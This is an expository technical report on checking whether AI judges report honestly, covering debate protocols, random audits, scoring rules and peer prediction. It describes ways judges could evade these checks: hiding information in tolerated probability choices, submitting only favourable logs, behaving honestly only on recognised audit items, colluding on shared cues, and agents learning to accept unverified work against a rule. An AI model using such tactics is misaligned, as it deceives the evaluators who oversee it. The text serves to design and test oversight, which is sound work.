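Debater A claims that a long computation outputs "yes" with a probability of at least two thirds. The computation may include human judgments or other outside information, so some steps are uncertain. At each step, A states the probability that the next bit of the computation is 1. The two debaters then jointly generate a random number that neither controls, and use it to set the bit to 1 with that probability. Debater B can stop the debate at any step and object to A's probability.

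If B objects to a step, the checker samples only that step, many times, and compares the average with the probability A gave. A loses if the difference is at least 1/(4d), where d is 150 times K, rounded up, and K measures how strongly small errors in the steps can affect the final answer. If B never objects, the checker accepts the last bit as the answer. When the right answer is "yes", A has a strategy that wins at least two thirds of the time, whatever B does.

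For an uncertain step, the protocol requires 192d² log 100 samples. With K = 1, that is about 20 million if the logarithm is natural. People could not supply that many judgments, so they could not meet this theoretical standard. A step that is ordinary computation needs no sampling because the checker can carry it out directly.

The protocol also needs an opponent that objects when it should. If both debaters tend to hide the same fault, B may not object, and the checker will accept A's answer without examining any step.

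Holland and colleagues identify a further limit that remains even when the verdict is correct and every stated probability is accurate enough to pass. With K = 1, the tolerance is 1/600, or about 0.0017. If the true probability is 0.500, A can state either 0.499 or 0.501 without losing an objection, and can use that choice to convey information about something the debate was not supposed to address. They show that the total information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, even if each round reveals very little.

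The proposed remedy checks for small deviations that persist over several rounds. It limits this strategy but does not stop a debater from conveying other information through the transcript.

Judges have a similar freedom when they write in ordinary language. A judge could correctly accept the date-sorting answer and cite only true facts, but choose facts that make its own developer's product look better than a rival's. Every certificate would pass, and the judge's verdict could match its assessment, but the reader would get a biased impression of the products.

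### Selected and missing evidence

Selective evidence can also make a verdict wrong. In *RAILS*, the agent that did the work assembles much of the evidence, and the judges see what it submits rather than everything it did. If a test passes only some of the time, the agent could run it repeatedly and submit only the log of a successful run. The log would be genuine, and the protected hardware would correctly confirm where it came from. To prevent this, the evaluator has to specify the required evidence beforehand, including how many runs the agent must report.

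Omissions are harder to detect than false statements because they leave no statement to check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in notes that AI systems write from recordings of medical consultations. Omissions are the most common error in such notes, making up 54 to 86% of errors in three published audits.

Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of notes, each containing a complete note and a copy with one error. In 298 pairs, they removed a fact from the copy, and in the other 202 they added or altered something. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight judge designs, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

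Rewording the instructions, automatically optimising the prompt and combining votes changed how readily the judges flagged a note, but did not make them usefully better at telling complete notes from incomplete ones.

Changing the task helped more. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, instead of asking it whether anything was missing. One version, which checked the facts separately, found 24.6% of the flawed notes and raised false alarms on 2.7% of the complete ones. Another, which did everything in a single prompt, found 36.9% and raised false alarms on 6.2%. Both still missed most omissions, and neither could handle a fact that was missing from its proper place but mentioned elsewhere in the note.

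An evaluator could treat the date-sorting answer the same way by listing the warnings it should contain, such as one about time zones, and having a checker look for each. The checker could then confirm part of what makes the answer helpful, although whoever writes the list may also forget a warning. A judge that accepts the answer without mentioning the missing warning may be hiding the fault, but judges overlook omissions so often that an honest mistake is more likely unless other evidence points to a misreport.

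## Hidden known-answer items and random human audits

No program can recompute whether an explanation is helpful, but people can grade some items and use the results to estimate how the judge did on the rest. An evaluator can hide items with established answers among the judge's ordinary work, or have people review a random sample of its verdicts.

Hiding known-answer items takes four steps:

1. Specialists independently grade some ordinary items under the judge's rubric, and the evaluator keeps those on which they agree.
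2. The evaluator places these items in the judge's queue at random positions, in the same format as the others.
3. The judge grades everything.
4. The evaluator compares the judge's verdicts on the hidden items with the specialists' verdicts, then retires the items in case they leak into training data.

A random audit needs no prepared answers:

1. The judge grades the whole batch, and the evaluator seals the verdicts so that nobody can change them.
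2. Only then does the evaluator draw a random sample.
3. Reviewers grade the sampled items without seeing the judge's verdicts.
4. The evaluator counts the mismatches.

*SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that respond to computer break-ins, includes a small blind review of this kind. The researchers chose 60 scoring points at random from across the benchmark, and a security expert graded ten attempts at each without seeing the scores from three AI judges. The expert's scores differed from the judges' by an average of 0.15 points. That is close agreement, but the average difference can be this small even if a judge misreports a few verdicts in a hundred.

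### How many verdicts to check

Suppose a judge misreports a share m of its verdicts, and the evaluator checks n of them, drawn at random from a much larger batch. Each draw misses the misreports with probability 1 − m, so all n draws miss them with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. The sample therefore contains at least one misreport with probability

P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ.

If the judge misreports 2% of its verdicts, an evaluator who checks 150 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one misreported verdict (1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.95). If all 150 prove correct, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the judge is wrong on less than about 2% of the batch.

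This calculation assumes that reviewers always recognise a wrong verdict. If they recognise only 70% of the misreports, the probability of catching at least one falls to 1 − (1 − 0.014)¹⁵⁰, or 88%.

A correct answer also shows that a judge's report is wrong, but not whether the judge misreported or made an honest mistake. If the judge makes honest mistakes on another 10% of items, the sample would contain about 15 of them, along with about three misreports. The evaluator could then run a stakes test on those 18 items.

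### Misreports about one developer

Suppose ten developers each supply a tenth of the items, and the judge misreports 2% of its verdicts on developer A's items and none of its verdicts on the rest. The overall misreport rate is then only 0.2%.

| Audit | Verdicts checked on A's products | Chance of catching a misreport |
|---|---|---|
| 150 from the whole batch | about 15 | 26% |
| 15 from each developer | 15 | 26% |
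| 150 from A only | 150 | 95% |
| 150 from each developer (1,500 in total) | 150 | 95% |

Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and samples each one separately. An evaluator who suspects the judge of favouring its own developer can concentrate the checks on A's items, and one who suspects leniency can check only the "safe" verdicts. Spreading the same 150 checks evenly doesn't help here, because what matters is how many of A's items the audit includes. Stratifying also ensures that small developers aren't left out. If A supplied 1% of the items, a random sample of 150 would contain none of them 22% of the time.

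An audit that samples some groups more heavily than others must weight its results to give a fair overall average. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, multiply the accuracy found in each group's sample by that group's share of all items, then add the results. They simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to exam questions, grouped by how confident the model said it was. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the overall accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when every group got the same number of checks, and 2.46 when larger groups got proportionately more. An evaluator with a fixed budget may therefore have to choose between looking for misreports about small developers and measuring the overall average precisely.

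*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a random audit also requires every item to have a known, non-zero chance of selection. For example, if reviewers never see confidential conversations, checking other items cannot rule out misreports about the confidential ones. Adding more judges does not solve this without further assumptions, such as that the judges' errors are independent.

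### Whether the judge can spot the audited items

Audit results generalise to the whole batch only if the judge treats audited items like the others. Suppose a judge misreports on 2% of items, but recognises 80% of the hidden known-answer items and reports honestly on those. Its misreport rate on the hidden items falls to 0.4%, and the chance of catching at least one misreport among 150 of them falls from 95% to 45%.

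Current models can often tell when someone is testing them. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, on which frontier models distinguished evaluations from real use with an AUROC of up to 0.83 (0.5 is chance). On transcripts that showed a model working as an agent, the AUROC reached 0.95. The paper also warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes of the models' activations could separate evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in all six models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't show that the models act on the information.

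These studies did not ask models to pick out known-answer items from a queue of similar ones, which should be harder. Their results still support taking hidden items from the judge's ordinary work, because questions from a public benchmark might stand out by their style, or the judge might remember them from training.

A random audit largely avoids this problem, because the evaluator chooses which items to audit only after the judge has graded them. But the judge may recognise that an entire batch is a trial run. Passing an audit of that batch would then be weak evidence about its verdicts in real use, so the evaluator needs to keep auditing after the trial.

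### When reviewers disagree

Borderline items rarely make good known-answer items, because specialists disagree about them. They are also the items a judge can misreport with the least risk of being proved wrong. A judge could therefore pass a test made up of clear cases and still misreport the borderline ones.

A random audit includes borderline items, for which the human verdict may be unreliable. Suppose that 60% of qualified specialists would call the answer about the locked car "unsafe". If three specialists were chosen at random, a majority of them would say "safe" 35% of the time, and an honest judge that agreed with most specialists would then count as wrong. If 90% of specialists would say "unsafe", this would happen only 3% of the time.

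Reviewers also make mistakes on clear items. If they mislabel 3%, an audit of 150 clear items would produce four or five false mismatches, more than the three real misreports expected at a 2% misreporting rate.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses items that 100 people have labelled and records the share who chose each label, rather than choosing a single correct answer. The car answer would be recorded as "60% unsafe", and neither verdict alone would count as an error. An evaluator could still look for patterns across many such items. If the judge reported "safe" for nearly all of one developer's divisive answers but for only 40% of everyone else's, it would be applying different standards, though perhaps sincerely. This approach is expensive, since 100 labels for each of 150 items means 15,000 gradings.

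### Correcting a panel's average score

Human labels can also correct a panel's average score, even if nobody knows why the panel was wrong. Some human labels are necessary because AI verdicts alone can't separate an answer's quality from a judge's preference for certain styles of presentation. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows this for judges that compare pairs of answers.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare several corrections. One of the simplest is called prediction-powered inference:

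corrected average = panel's average on unlabelled items − panel's average error on labelled items.

Suppose a panel grades 10,000 chatbot answers and reviewers label a random 200 of them.

| | Reviewers: safe | Reviewers: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: safe | 138 | 24 |
| Panel: unsafe | 6 | 32 |

The panel marked 162 of the 200 answers "safe" and the reviewers marked 144, so the panel overstated safety by 9 percentage points. If it marked 80% of the other 9,800 answers "safe", the corrected share of safe answers is 71%, with a 95% margin of error of about 5.3 points. The 200 human labels alone would give 72%, with a margin of 6.2 points, so the panel's other 9,800 verdicts improve the precision only modestly.

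Chen and colleagues tested these methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. For each of three pairs of models, they used 10% of the human votes (about 40 to 50) and treated the rest as unknown. For some combinations of judge and models, the 90% confidence intervals based on uncorrected AI verdicts never contained the true win rate. A refined correction that relies less on uninformative judges produced intervals that contained it close to the intended 90% of the time. But these intervals were 27 to 30 points wide, too wide to show which of two closely matched models wins more often.

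The correction works equally well for mistakes and misreports, as long as the judge behaves the same way on labelled and unlabelled items. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, proves a version of this for yes-or-no questions on which judges err independently. A judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, because an evaluator who knows its record can reverse its verdicts. A consistently dishonest judge could therefore contribute to an accurate score. But a larger panel needs more labels to establish its judges' records, and *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) treats the choice of panel size as dependent on the number of labels available.

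Evaluators can reduce labelling by estimating a judge's error rates on one model's answers and using those rates to correct the judge's scores for another model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can reverse a comparison between models. The paper measures a judge by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.53 for answers from a Qwen model but only 0.18 for answers from an older Gemma model. Mistral Large showed a similar gap as a judge, so favouritism towards Gemma's own family is not the obvious explanation. In this case study, correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put the weaker model ahead with high confidence. Evaluators who compare developers should therefore label a sample of answers from each developer's models.

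If the evaluator needs a pass or fail instead of an average, *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a test that limits the risk of certifying an unsafe model. Suppose a chatbot should give unsafe answers less than 5% of the time, and the judge flags 80% of unsafe answers and 10% of safe ones. If exactly 5% of the chatbot's answers were unsafe, the judge would flag 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95 = 13.5% of all answers.

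The test's cut-off is below 13.5% because the judge's error rates are estimates. With 10,000 AI verdicts, labels for 100 unsafe and 900 safe answers, and a 5% risk of wrongful certification, the cut-off is about 11.8%. With labels for only 100 safe answers instead of 900, it falls to 8.8%, and even a perfectly safe chatbot would usually fail because the judge flags 10% of safe answers.

### How many labels a judge can save

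*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that an AI judge can replace at most half of the human labels if it is no more accurate than the model it grades. Evaluators hope that a good judge will replace most of them.

The proof covers right-or-wrong scores and a random sample of human labels. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's marks and the correct marks. Even with unlimited AI verdicts, an unbiased correction needs at least 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as would be needed for the same precision without a judge. If the judge's marks are right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model's answers, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the correction still needs at least half as many human labels.

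For example, suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and such a judge grades 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong answers accurately. The judge rejects 90 of the 100 wrong answers, but it also rejects 90 of the 900 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.39, so an evaluation that would have needed 400 human labels still needs about 244.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the most labels that judges could save on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. With right-or-wrong marks, the judges could save at most half the labels, except when strong models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Judges can save more when grading is easier than the task itself. For example, if a judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model it grades, the maximum reduction in labels rises from a factor of two to a factor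 of eight.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people needs to be checked against labels. A judge that agrees with the correct marks 85% of the time could overstate one model's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15. Without further information, its uncorrected scores can reliably rank two models only if they differ by more than 30 points.

Choi and colleagues had eight models grade one another and found that only 6 of the 56 pairings would save human labels on MMLU-Pro, a harder set of exam questions, and none would on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5, it was right 84% of the time, yet correcting its errors would have taken four times as many human labels as grading a random sample by hand. This is partly because the study's correction method works backwards from the judge's estimated error rates. Chen and colleagues prove that this method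 is less precise than prediction-powered inference.

### The UK AI Security Institute's framework

Instead of correcting one average, an evaluator can estimate several biases together. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, describe a framework for this that they developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It models each score as depending on the grader and on features of the answer, such as its length or the model that wrote it. A simple version for detecting favouritism towards developer A would be

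g(expected score) = β₀ + β₁G + β₂A + β₃GA,

where G is 1 for an AI judge and 0 for a human, A is 1 for developer A's answers and 0 for others, and g converts the score to a suitable scale. The coefficient β₁ shows how much more generous the AI judge is than people in general, and β₃ shows how much extra credit it gives A. If people accept 70% of both A's and B's answers, while the judge accepts 80% of A's and 70% of B's, then β₁ is zero and β₃ is positive.

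The framework gives a range of plausible values for each coefficient, which is useful when there are few human grades. The UK AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* explains that researchers can assess the judge and answer their main research question in the same analysis. The framework does not guarantee that any given verdict is correct, and its estimates depend on including the right factors. If a judge is lenient only when the prompt mentions a shutdown, a statistical model with no term for that cue will not identify the cause.

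### Sending uncertain items to people

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) offers a guarantee about the verdicts an evaluator accepts. A cheap judge grades each pair of answers first. If it isn't confident enough, the pair goes to a stronger judge. If no judge is confident enough, the system gives no verdict, and the evaluator can send the pair to a person.

To measure a judge's confidence, *Trust or Escalate* asks it about the same pair up to five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences in the prompt. Confidence is low if the answers vary. The system then sets the confidence threshold using pairs that people have already compared. It starts near certainty and lowers the threshold step by step, each time calculating an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with the human majority. It stops before that limit exceeds the tolerated rate.

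If the tolerated rate is α, the guarantee is

P(judge agrees with the human majority, given that it returns a verdict) ≥ 1 − α.

This holds with a chosen probability, such as 90%, over the random choice of labelled pairs. In a test on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, the system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs and returned verdicts on 55.7% of pairs. Raising the target to 95% cut the share of pairs that received verdicts to 28.9%.

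The guarantee covers agreement with people on average, so the tolerated 10% of disagreements could all concern one developer. Dorner and colleagues add that if a judge abstains more often on answers from better or worse models, averaging only the verdicts it returns can bias a comparison. Escalation based on uncertainty would also miss a judge that confidently reports "safe" when it assesses an answer as unsafe, so human reviewers need to check a random sample of confident verdicts too.

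## Scoring rules that reward truthful reports

The checks described so far are used to look for misreports a judge has already made. A scoring rule is meant to prevent them by giving an honest report a higher expected score than any other report. For an AI judge, the score is only a number, which a developer can use in training or show to the judge in a later prompt.

### When the correct answer becomes known

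Suppose a judge has to report the probability that the answer about the locked car is unsafe, and specialists later settle the question. Let q be the probability in the judge's own assessment and r the probability it reports. Let y be 1 if the answer turns out to be unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The Brier score, a standard rule for forecasts, gives the judge a penalty of (y − r)². The judge's expected penalty is

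q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the expected penalty is smallest when r = q. Statisticians call a rule proper if an honest report always has the best expected score. Under the Brier score, a judge whose probability estimate is 0.55 has an expected penalty of 0.25 if it reports 0.55 and 0.41 if it reports 0.95.

Some simple rules are not proper. One such rule would have the judge report a probability r that the answer is unsafe, then score r if it is unsafe and 1 − r if it is safe. A judge that believes the probability is 0.55 would expect a score of 0.505 from reporting 0.55 and 0.55 from reporting 1. The logarithmic score is proper. It is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the actual outcome, so confident mistakes score very low. If the car answer turns out to be safe, a report of 0.55 scores ln 0.45 = −0.80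 and a report of 0.95 scores ln 0.05 = −3.00.

A proper rule rewards honest reporting even when the judge's assessment is wrong. A judge that overlooks the alarm detail and puts the probability at 0.10 still expects its best score from reporting 0.10. But a good score does not prove honesty, because a well-informed judge that slightly slants its reports can outscore an honest judge that knows less.

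The score also has to outweigh any other goal the judge has. Suppose the judge tends to protect the chatbot from withdrawal, and values this at b(1 − r) on the same scale as the penalty. Its best report is then q − b/2. With b = 0.2, a judge that puts the probability at 0.55 reports 0.45, which changes the verdict from "unsafe" to "safe". Making the penalty ten times larger would reduce the shift from 0.10 to 0.01.

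Proper scoring requires correct answers for at least some items. An evaluator can score the judge on a hidden random sample, and honesty remains the judge's best policy on every item if the judge cannot tell which items will be scored.

### Peer prediction

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) proposed peer prediction, a method for questions whose correct answers never become available. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues) explains how it works. The evaluator predicts a second judge's verdict from the first judge's reported verdict and known statistics about how the judges' assessments are related. The evaluator then uses a proper scoring rule to score the prediction against the verdict the second judge reports, and gives that score to the first judge.

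Suppose two judges grade a set of items, half of which deserve "pass" and half "fail". Each judge assesses 80% of the items correctly, and their errors are independent. The probability that they reach the same assessment, because both are right or both are wrong, is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The evaluator converts a judge's report of "fail" into a 68% prediction that the other judge will also report "fail", and a report of "pass" into a 32% prediction that the other will report "fail". If the second judge reports honestly, the first judge's expected Brier penalty is 0.22 for an honest report and 0.35 for the opposite report.

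Honest reporting by both judges is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing its behaviour alone. The original method assumes that the evaluator knows the statistics exactly and that the judges know them too. It also needs the judges' assessments to be related. In *Theorist Toolbox*, a draft on using AI in economic theory, Koren (2026) notes that if the quantity used for scoring is independent of a judge's own assessment, the judge does at least as well by giving the same report every time as by reporting honestly.

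Honesty is not the only equilibrium. If the second judge always reports "pass", the first judge does best by always reporting "pass" too, and its penalty falls to (1 − 0.68)² = 0.10, less than half the 0.22 for an honest judge. If both judges reverse every verdict, each also has a penalty of 0.22. The theorem therefore shows that a judge has no reason to misreport when the rest of the panel is honest, but it doesn't show that a panel will become honest.

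Researchers have since found methods that don't require knowing the statistics in advance. Lu and colleagues describe two. One estimates from many similar items how reports are related, and the other asks each participant to predict what the others will report.

### Paying for agreement

The simplest way to score judges over many items is to reward two judges whenever they agree. Suppose 90% of the items deserve "pass" and each judge is independently correct 80% of the time. Two honest judges would agree on 68% of items (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but two judges that always reported "pass" would agree on all of them. When most items deserve "pass", a judge may gain from this strategy even if the other judge is honest. Here, the honest judge reports "pass" on 74% of items (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so a judge that always reports "pass" would match it 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a judge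 that reports honestly.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction called correlated agreement. It takes the rate at which the judges agree on the same item and subtracts the rate at which one judge's report on an item matches the other's report on a different item. The table shows the result for the original example, in which half the items deserve each verdict.

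| What both judges report | Agreement on the same item | Agreement across different items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their assessments | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Pass" every time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| The reverse of their assessments | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| "Pass" if the answer contains a bulleted list | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for always reporting "pass". It cannot distinguish honest judges from judges that reverse every verdict, but a few items with known answers would distinguish them.

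The last row shows a more serious problem. Half the answers in this case contain a bulleted list, and the lists have nothing to do with quality. Judges that report whether there is a list always agree on the same item but agree only half the time on different items, so they score 0.50, nearly three times as much as honest judges. Honest judges would score only 0.50 even if they never made a mistake. The judges don't need to communicate to report the list, because both can see it.

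If one judge switches to reporting lists while the other remains honest, the one that switches earns nothing, because lists do not predict honest verdicts. Once both report lists, a judge that returns to honesty also earns nothing. Lu and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gao and colleagues (2016), who studied students grading one another's work and identified an equilibrium in which everyone used a low-effort shortcut.

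If the evaluator knows the feature, it can compute the score separately for answers with and without lists. Judges that report the feature then give a constant report within each group and earn nothing, while honest judges still earn 0.18. Lu and colleagues similarly reward a written review of a research paper for how much better it predicts another review than a summary of the paper does, so repeating the summary earns little. This approach doesn't help with a shared feature that nobody has thought of.

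Zhang and colleagues also point out that most guarantees concern the average score, and so assume that a score's value to the participant is proportional to the score. The assumption fails if only the highest scores earn a reward. One rule they discuss, the Peer Truth Serum, gives a higher score for agreement on a rare verdict. In the example where 90% of items deserve "pass", each judge reports "fail" on 26% of items, so agreement on "fail" scores 1/0.26 = 3.85 and agreement on "pass" scores 1/0.74 = 1.35. An honest judge averages 1.17 per item, compared with 1.00 for a judge that always reports "fail". But always reporting "fail" earns the top score on 26% of items, compared with 10% for honest reporting, so a judge rewarded only for top scores would earn more by always reporting "fail".

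One remedy is to make each judge's chance of winning a fixed prize proportional to its score. Honesty is then best for any judge that prefers winning to losing. But the lottery adds noise, which makes it harder to distinguish informative reports from uninformative ones.

### Peer prediction with a weak expert

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to written answers by language models. In each round, one model's answer is the source and another model's answer is the target. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely the target's answer is, with and without seeing the source's answer. The scores are

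source's score = log P(target | source) − log P(target),

expert's score = log P(target | source) + log P(target).

The source earns a high score if its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. The expert earns the logarithmic score for both of its predictions, so it does best by stating the probabilities it believes. The models that write the answers take turns as source and target. No one needs to know the correct answer to compute the scores.

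In the example of the two 80% accurate judges, the expert gives each of the target's possible verdicts a probability of 0.50 before it sees the source's verdict. Afterwards it gives 0.68 to the verdict that matches the source's and 0.32 to the other. The source earns ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31 when the two judges agree and ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45 when they differ, so it earns 0.07 on average.

Qiu and colleagues prove that if all the models share the same prior beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium yields a higher score. This is consistent with the example with bulleted lists, because the proof assumes that each participant can report only its own answer or a transformation of it, which excludes reports based on a cue that several participants can see.

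The theorem also has an approximate version for models with different beliefs, provided there are enough participants and experts. Suppose the questions have two possible answers and both of the theorem's limits on how much beliefs vary are 0.5. To guarantee with 95% probability that no one gains more than 0.1 by deviating, the formula gives 626 participants and 626 experts. That guarantee would be too loose to be useful in the example, where the average score for honesty is only 0.07. Smaller pools may also work, because the formula gives a sufficient number rather than the minimum.

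The training experiment used far fewer models. Qiu and colleagues took questions from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects and discarded the correct answers. Four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered the questions, and a model with only 135 million parameters served as the expert. The researchers first trained a Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge with 7 billion parameters.

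In the evaluation experiments, larger Llama models generally earned higher scores than smaller ones. Qiu and colleagues then instructed copies of the same model to answer either honestly or deceptively, and tested how well the scores distinguished the two groups. Ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the size gap between participants and expert grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert.

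The proposed explanation is that an expert that can work out the answer itself has little use for the source. A weak expert relies on the source, so honest answers help that expert more and deceptive ones mislead it more. The trend also appeared with a model that was not instructed to deceive but had learned to mislead people during ordinary training on human feedback.

A larger gap did not always help, however. In one set of comparisons, a 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter participant higher on 80% of questions. A 7-billion-parameter expert did equally well with a 1.5-billion-parameter participant, but a 3-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 7-billion-parameter participant higher only 44% of the time.

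Peer prediction scores were also weakly correlated with whether individual answers were correct. The correlation was at most 0.19 and fell to −0.16 with the largest expert, while an ordinary judge of that size reached 0.24. Scores averaged over whole subjects were more closely related to accuracy in mathematics and science than elsewhere, and had almost no relation to it in the humanities.

The main limitation for a panel is that a shared misreport can change which answers score highly. When at least two of the four participants were deceptive, scoring with a 7-billion-parameter expert rewarded deception over honesty. Scoring with a much smaller expert usually still favoured honesty, but the results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems do not cover collusion.

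These participants were answering questions, not grading other models' answers. In a panel, each judge's written verdict could take the place of an answer. But the scored answers were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and mostly reasoning, so the reasoning affected the score far more than the conclusion did. A judge could probably earn a good score with an informative rationale that ended in a dishonest verdict.

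### Peer Elicitation Games

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) uses a system that is closer to a panel. One model, the generator, writes an answer, and several models built on different base models act as judges, marking it correct or incorrect. The method rewards each judge according to the other judges' reports and rewards the generator when the majority verdict matches the label it was aiming for.

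The work is a response to an earlier method that rewarded one generator and one judge for agreeing. Under that method, a judge that recognised a wrong answer could get a higher reward by calling it correct.

To score two judges, the newer method divides the items into two halves and makes a table for each half, counting how often the judges gave each pair of verdicts. If a is the number of times both reported "pass", d the number of times both reported "fail", and b and c the numbers of the two kinds of disagreement, the table's determinant is ad − bc. The payment is the product of the two determinants. With 100 items in each half, the 80% accurate judges from the example would produce these typical values:

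| What both judges report | a, b, c, d in each half | Determinant | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their assessments | 34, 16, 16, 34 | 900 | 810,000 |
| "Pass" every time | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the answer contains a list | 50, 0, 0, 50 | 2,500 | 6,250,000 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that honesty maximises a judge's expected payment whatever the other judges do. Like the proof by Qiu and colleagues, theirs excludes the case where judges report a shared feature, and in the example doing so again earns more than honesty. Other strategies can also earn the same as honesty. If one judge reverses every verdict, both determinants become −900, and their product is still 810,000.

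After each round, the method raises the probability of verdicts that increased the reward, while keeping each judge close to a reference policy such as truthful reporting. The proof that the judges settle at an honest equilibrium therefore applies to judges that start near honesty, not to judges that already habitually misreport.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy gains of more than 10% over existing methods on exam and science questions. They also report that models with 7 billion parameters matched or outperformed models with 65 billion. The experiments measured accuracy but did not test whether the judges' verdicts matched their own assessments. The different base models would make a shared shortcut less likely if they responded to different features, but this is worth checking because mixed panels have shown correlated errors.

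### Information-based scores under attack

An evaluator can also ask a model whether two answers contain information about the same source, instead of asking which is better. Robertson and Koyejo (2025), in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, give a model pairs of texts, such as two summaries of one document or summaries of two different documents. The model says which pairs share a source. Their score is

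share of same-source pairs recognised + share of different-source pairs recognised − 1.

This estimates a lower bound on an information measure based on total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between each pair of reports' actual probability and its probability if the reports were unrelated. In the example, honest judges produce the four pairs of verdicts with probabilities 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34, compared with 0.25 each for unrelated reports. The measure is therefore ½ × 4 × 0.09 = 0.18, the same as the correlated agreement score.

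The method relies on the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that a participant cannot make its report share more information with another report just by transforming what it knows. Robertson and Koyejo tested the score against attacks that made answers more uniform while preserving their content. Under these attacks, the score distinguished faithful from problematic answers with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.77, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for ordinary AI judges and 0.5 for chance.

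The theorem does not apply if participants share a source of randomness, and Robertson and Koyejo say that the score can fail when participants add shared but unhelpful content. For example, if two judges report whether an answer contains a list, the information their reports share is about the list.

### Whether a judge responds to the score

All these theorems assume that participants choose their reports to get a high score. A language model with fixed weights has no reason to do this if it never sees the score. A score can affect a judge's later behaviour only if a developer trains the judge on it or the judge's prompt includes it as feedback.

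A score may still help an evaluator measure honesty without changing it. Qiu and colleagues found that training ordinary Llama models with the peer prediction reward barely changed them, so they suggest that the scores can also be used to compare such models without this training. From the theory alone, one would expect peer prediction to work only on models trained with its reward.

Where the score does affect behaviour, the judge learns to do whatever raises its score, which may not be reporting honestly. If training on correlated agreement happened to push two judges towards reporting lists, further training would reinforce that habit. Guarantees about average scores also apply less directly when training uses only the ranking of answers, as Qiu and colleagues' does.

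### Why agents accept unverified work

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, November 2026) shows how feedback alone can teach AI agents to break a rule about evidence. In each of the ten episodes of a game that Shi and colleagues designed, two agents complete separate tasks and then accept or reject each other's work. The rule allows an agent to accept only if it has received the other's complete work log. In the main version, the logs are typically 3,000 to 17,000 characters long but the agents can exchange only about 1,000, so the rule requires them to reject.

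The reward uses a different standard, giving an agent 10 points when its verdict matches whether the other agent's work was correct. The work is correct 87% of the time, so without evidence, accepting earns an average of 8.7 points and rejecting earns 1.3. The agents remember this feedback and write private notes on it after each episode.

With the untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, both agents followed the rule in the first episode. By the sixth, every agent had accepted work without the log at least once. In one run, an agent was told that its rejections were wrong. It wrote that it shouldn't automatically reject work when the log was missing, and then accepted the work. Luo and colleagues call an episode collusive if both agents accept work without the logs, whether or not they agreed to do so.

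Such an agent may be reporting its assessment honestly. If it thinks the work is probably correct, "accept" is its best guess about correctness, which is what it is rewarded for. But the rule requires it to report whether it has received the evidence, and it no longer does so.

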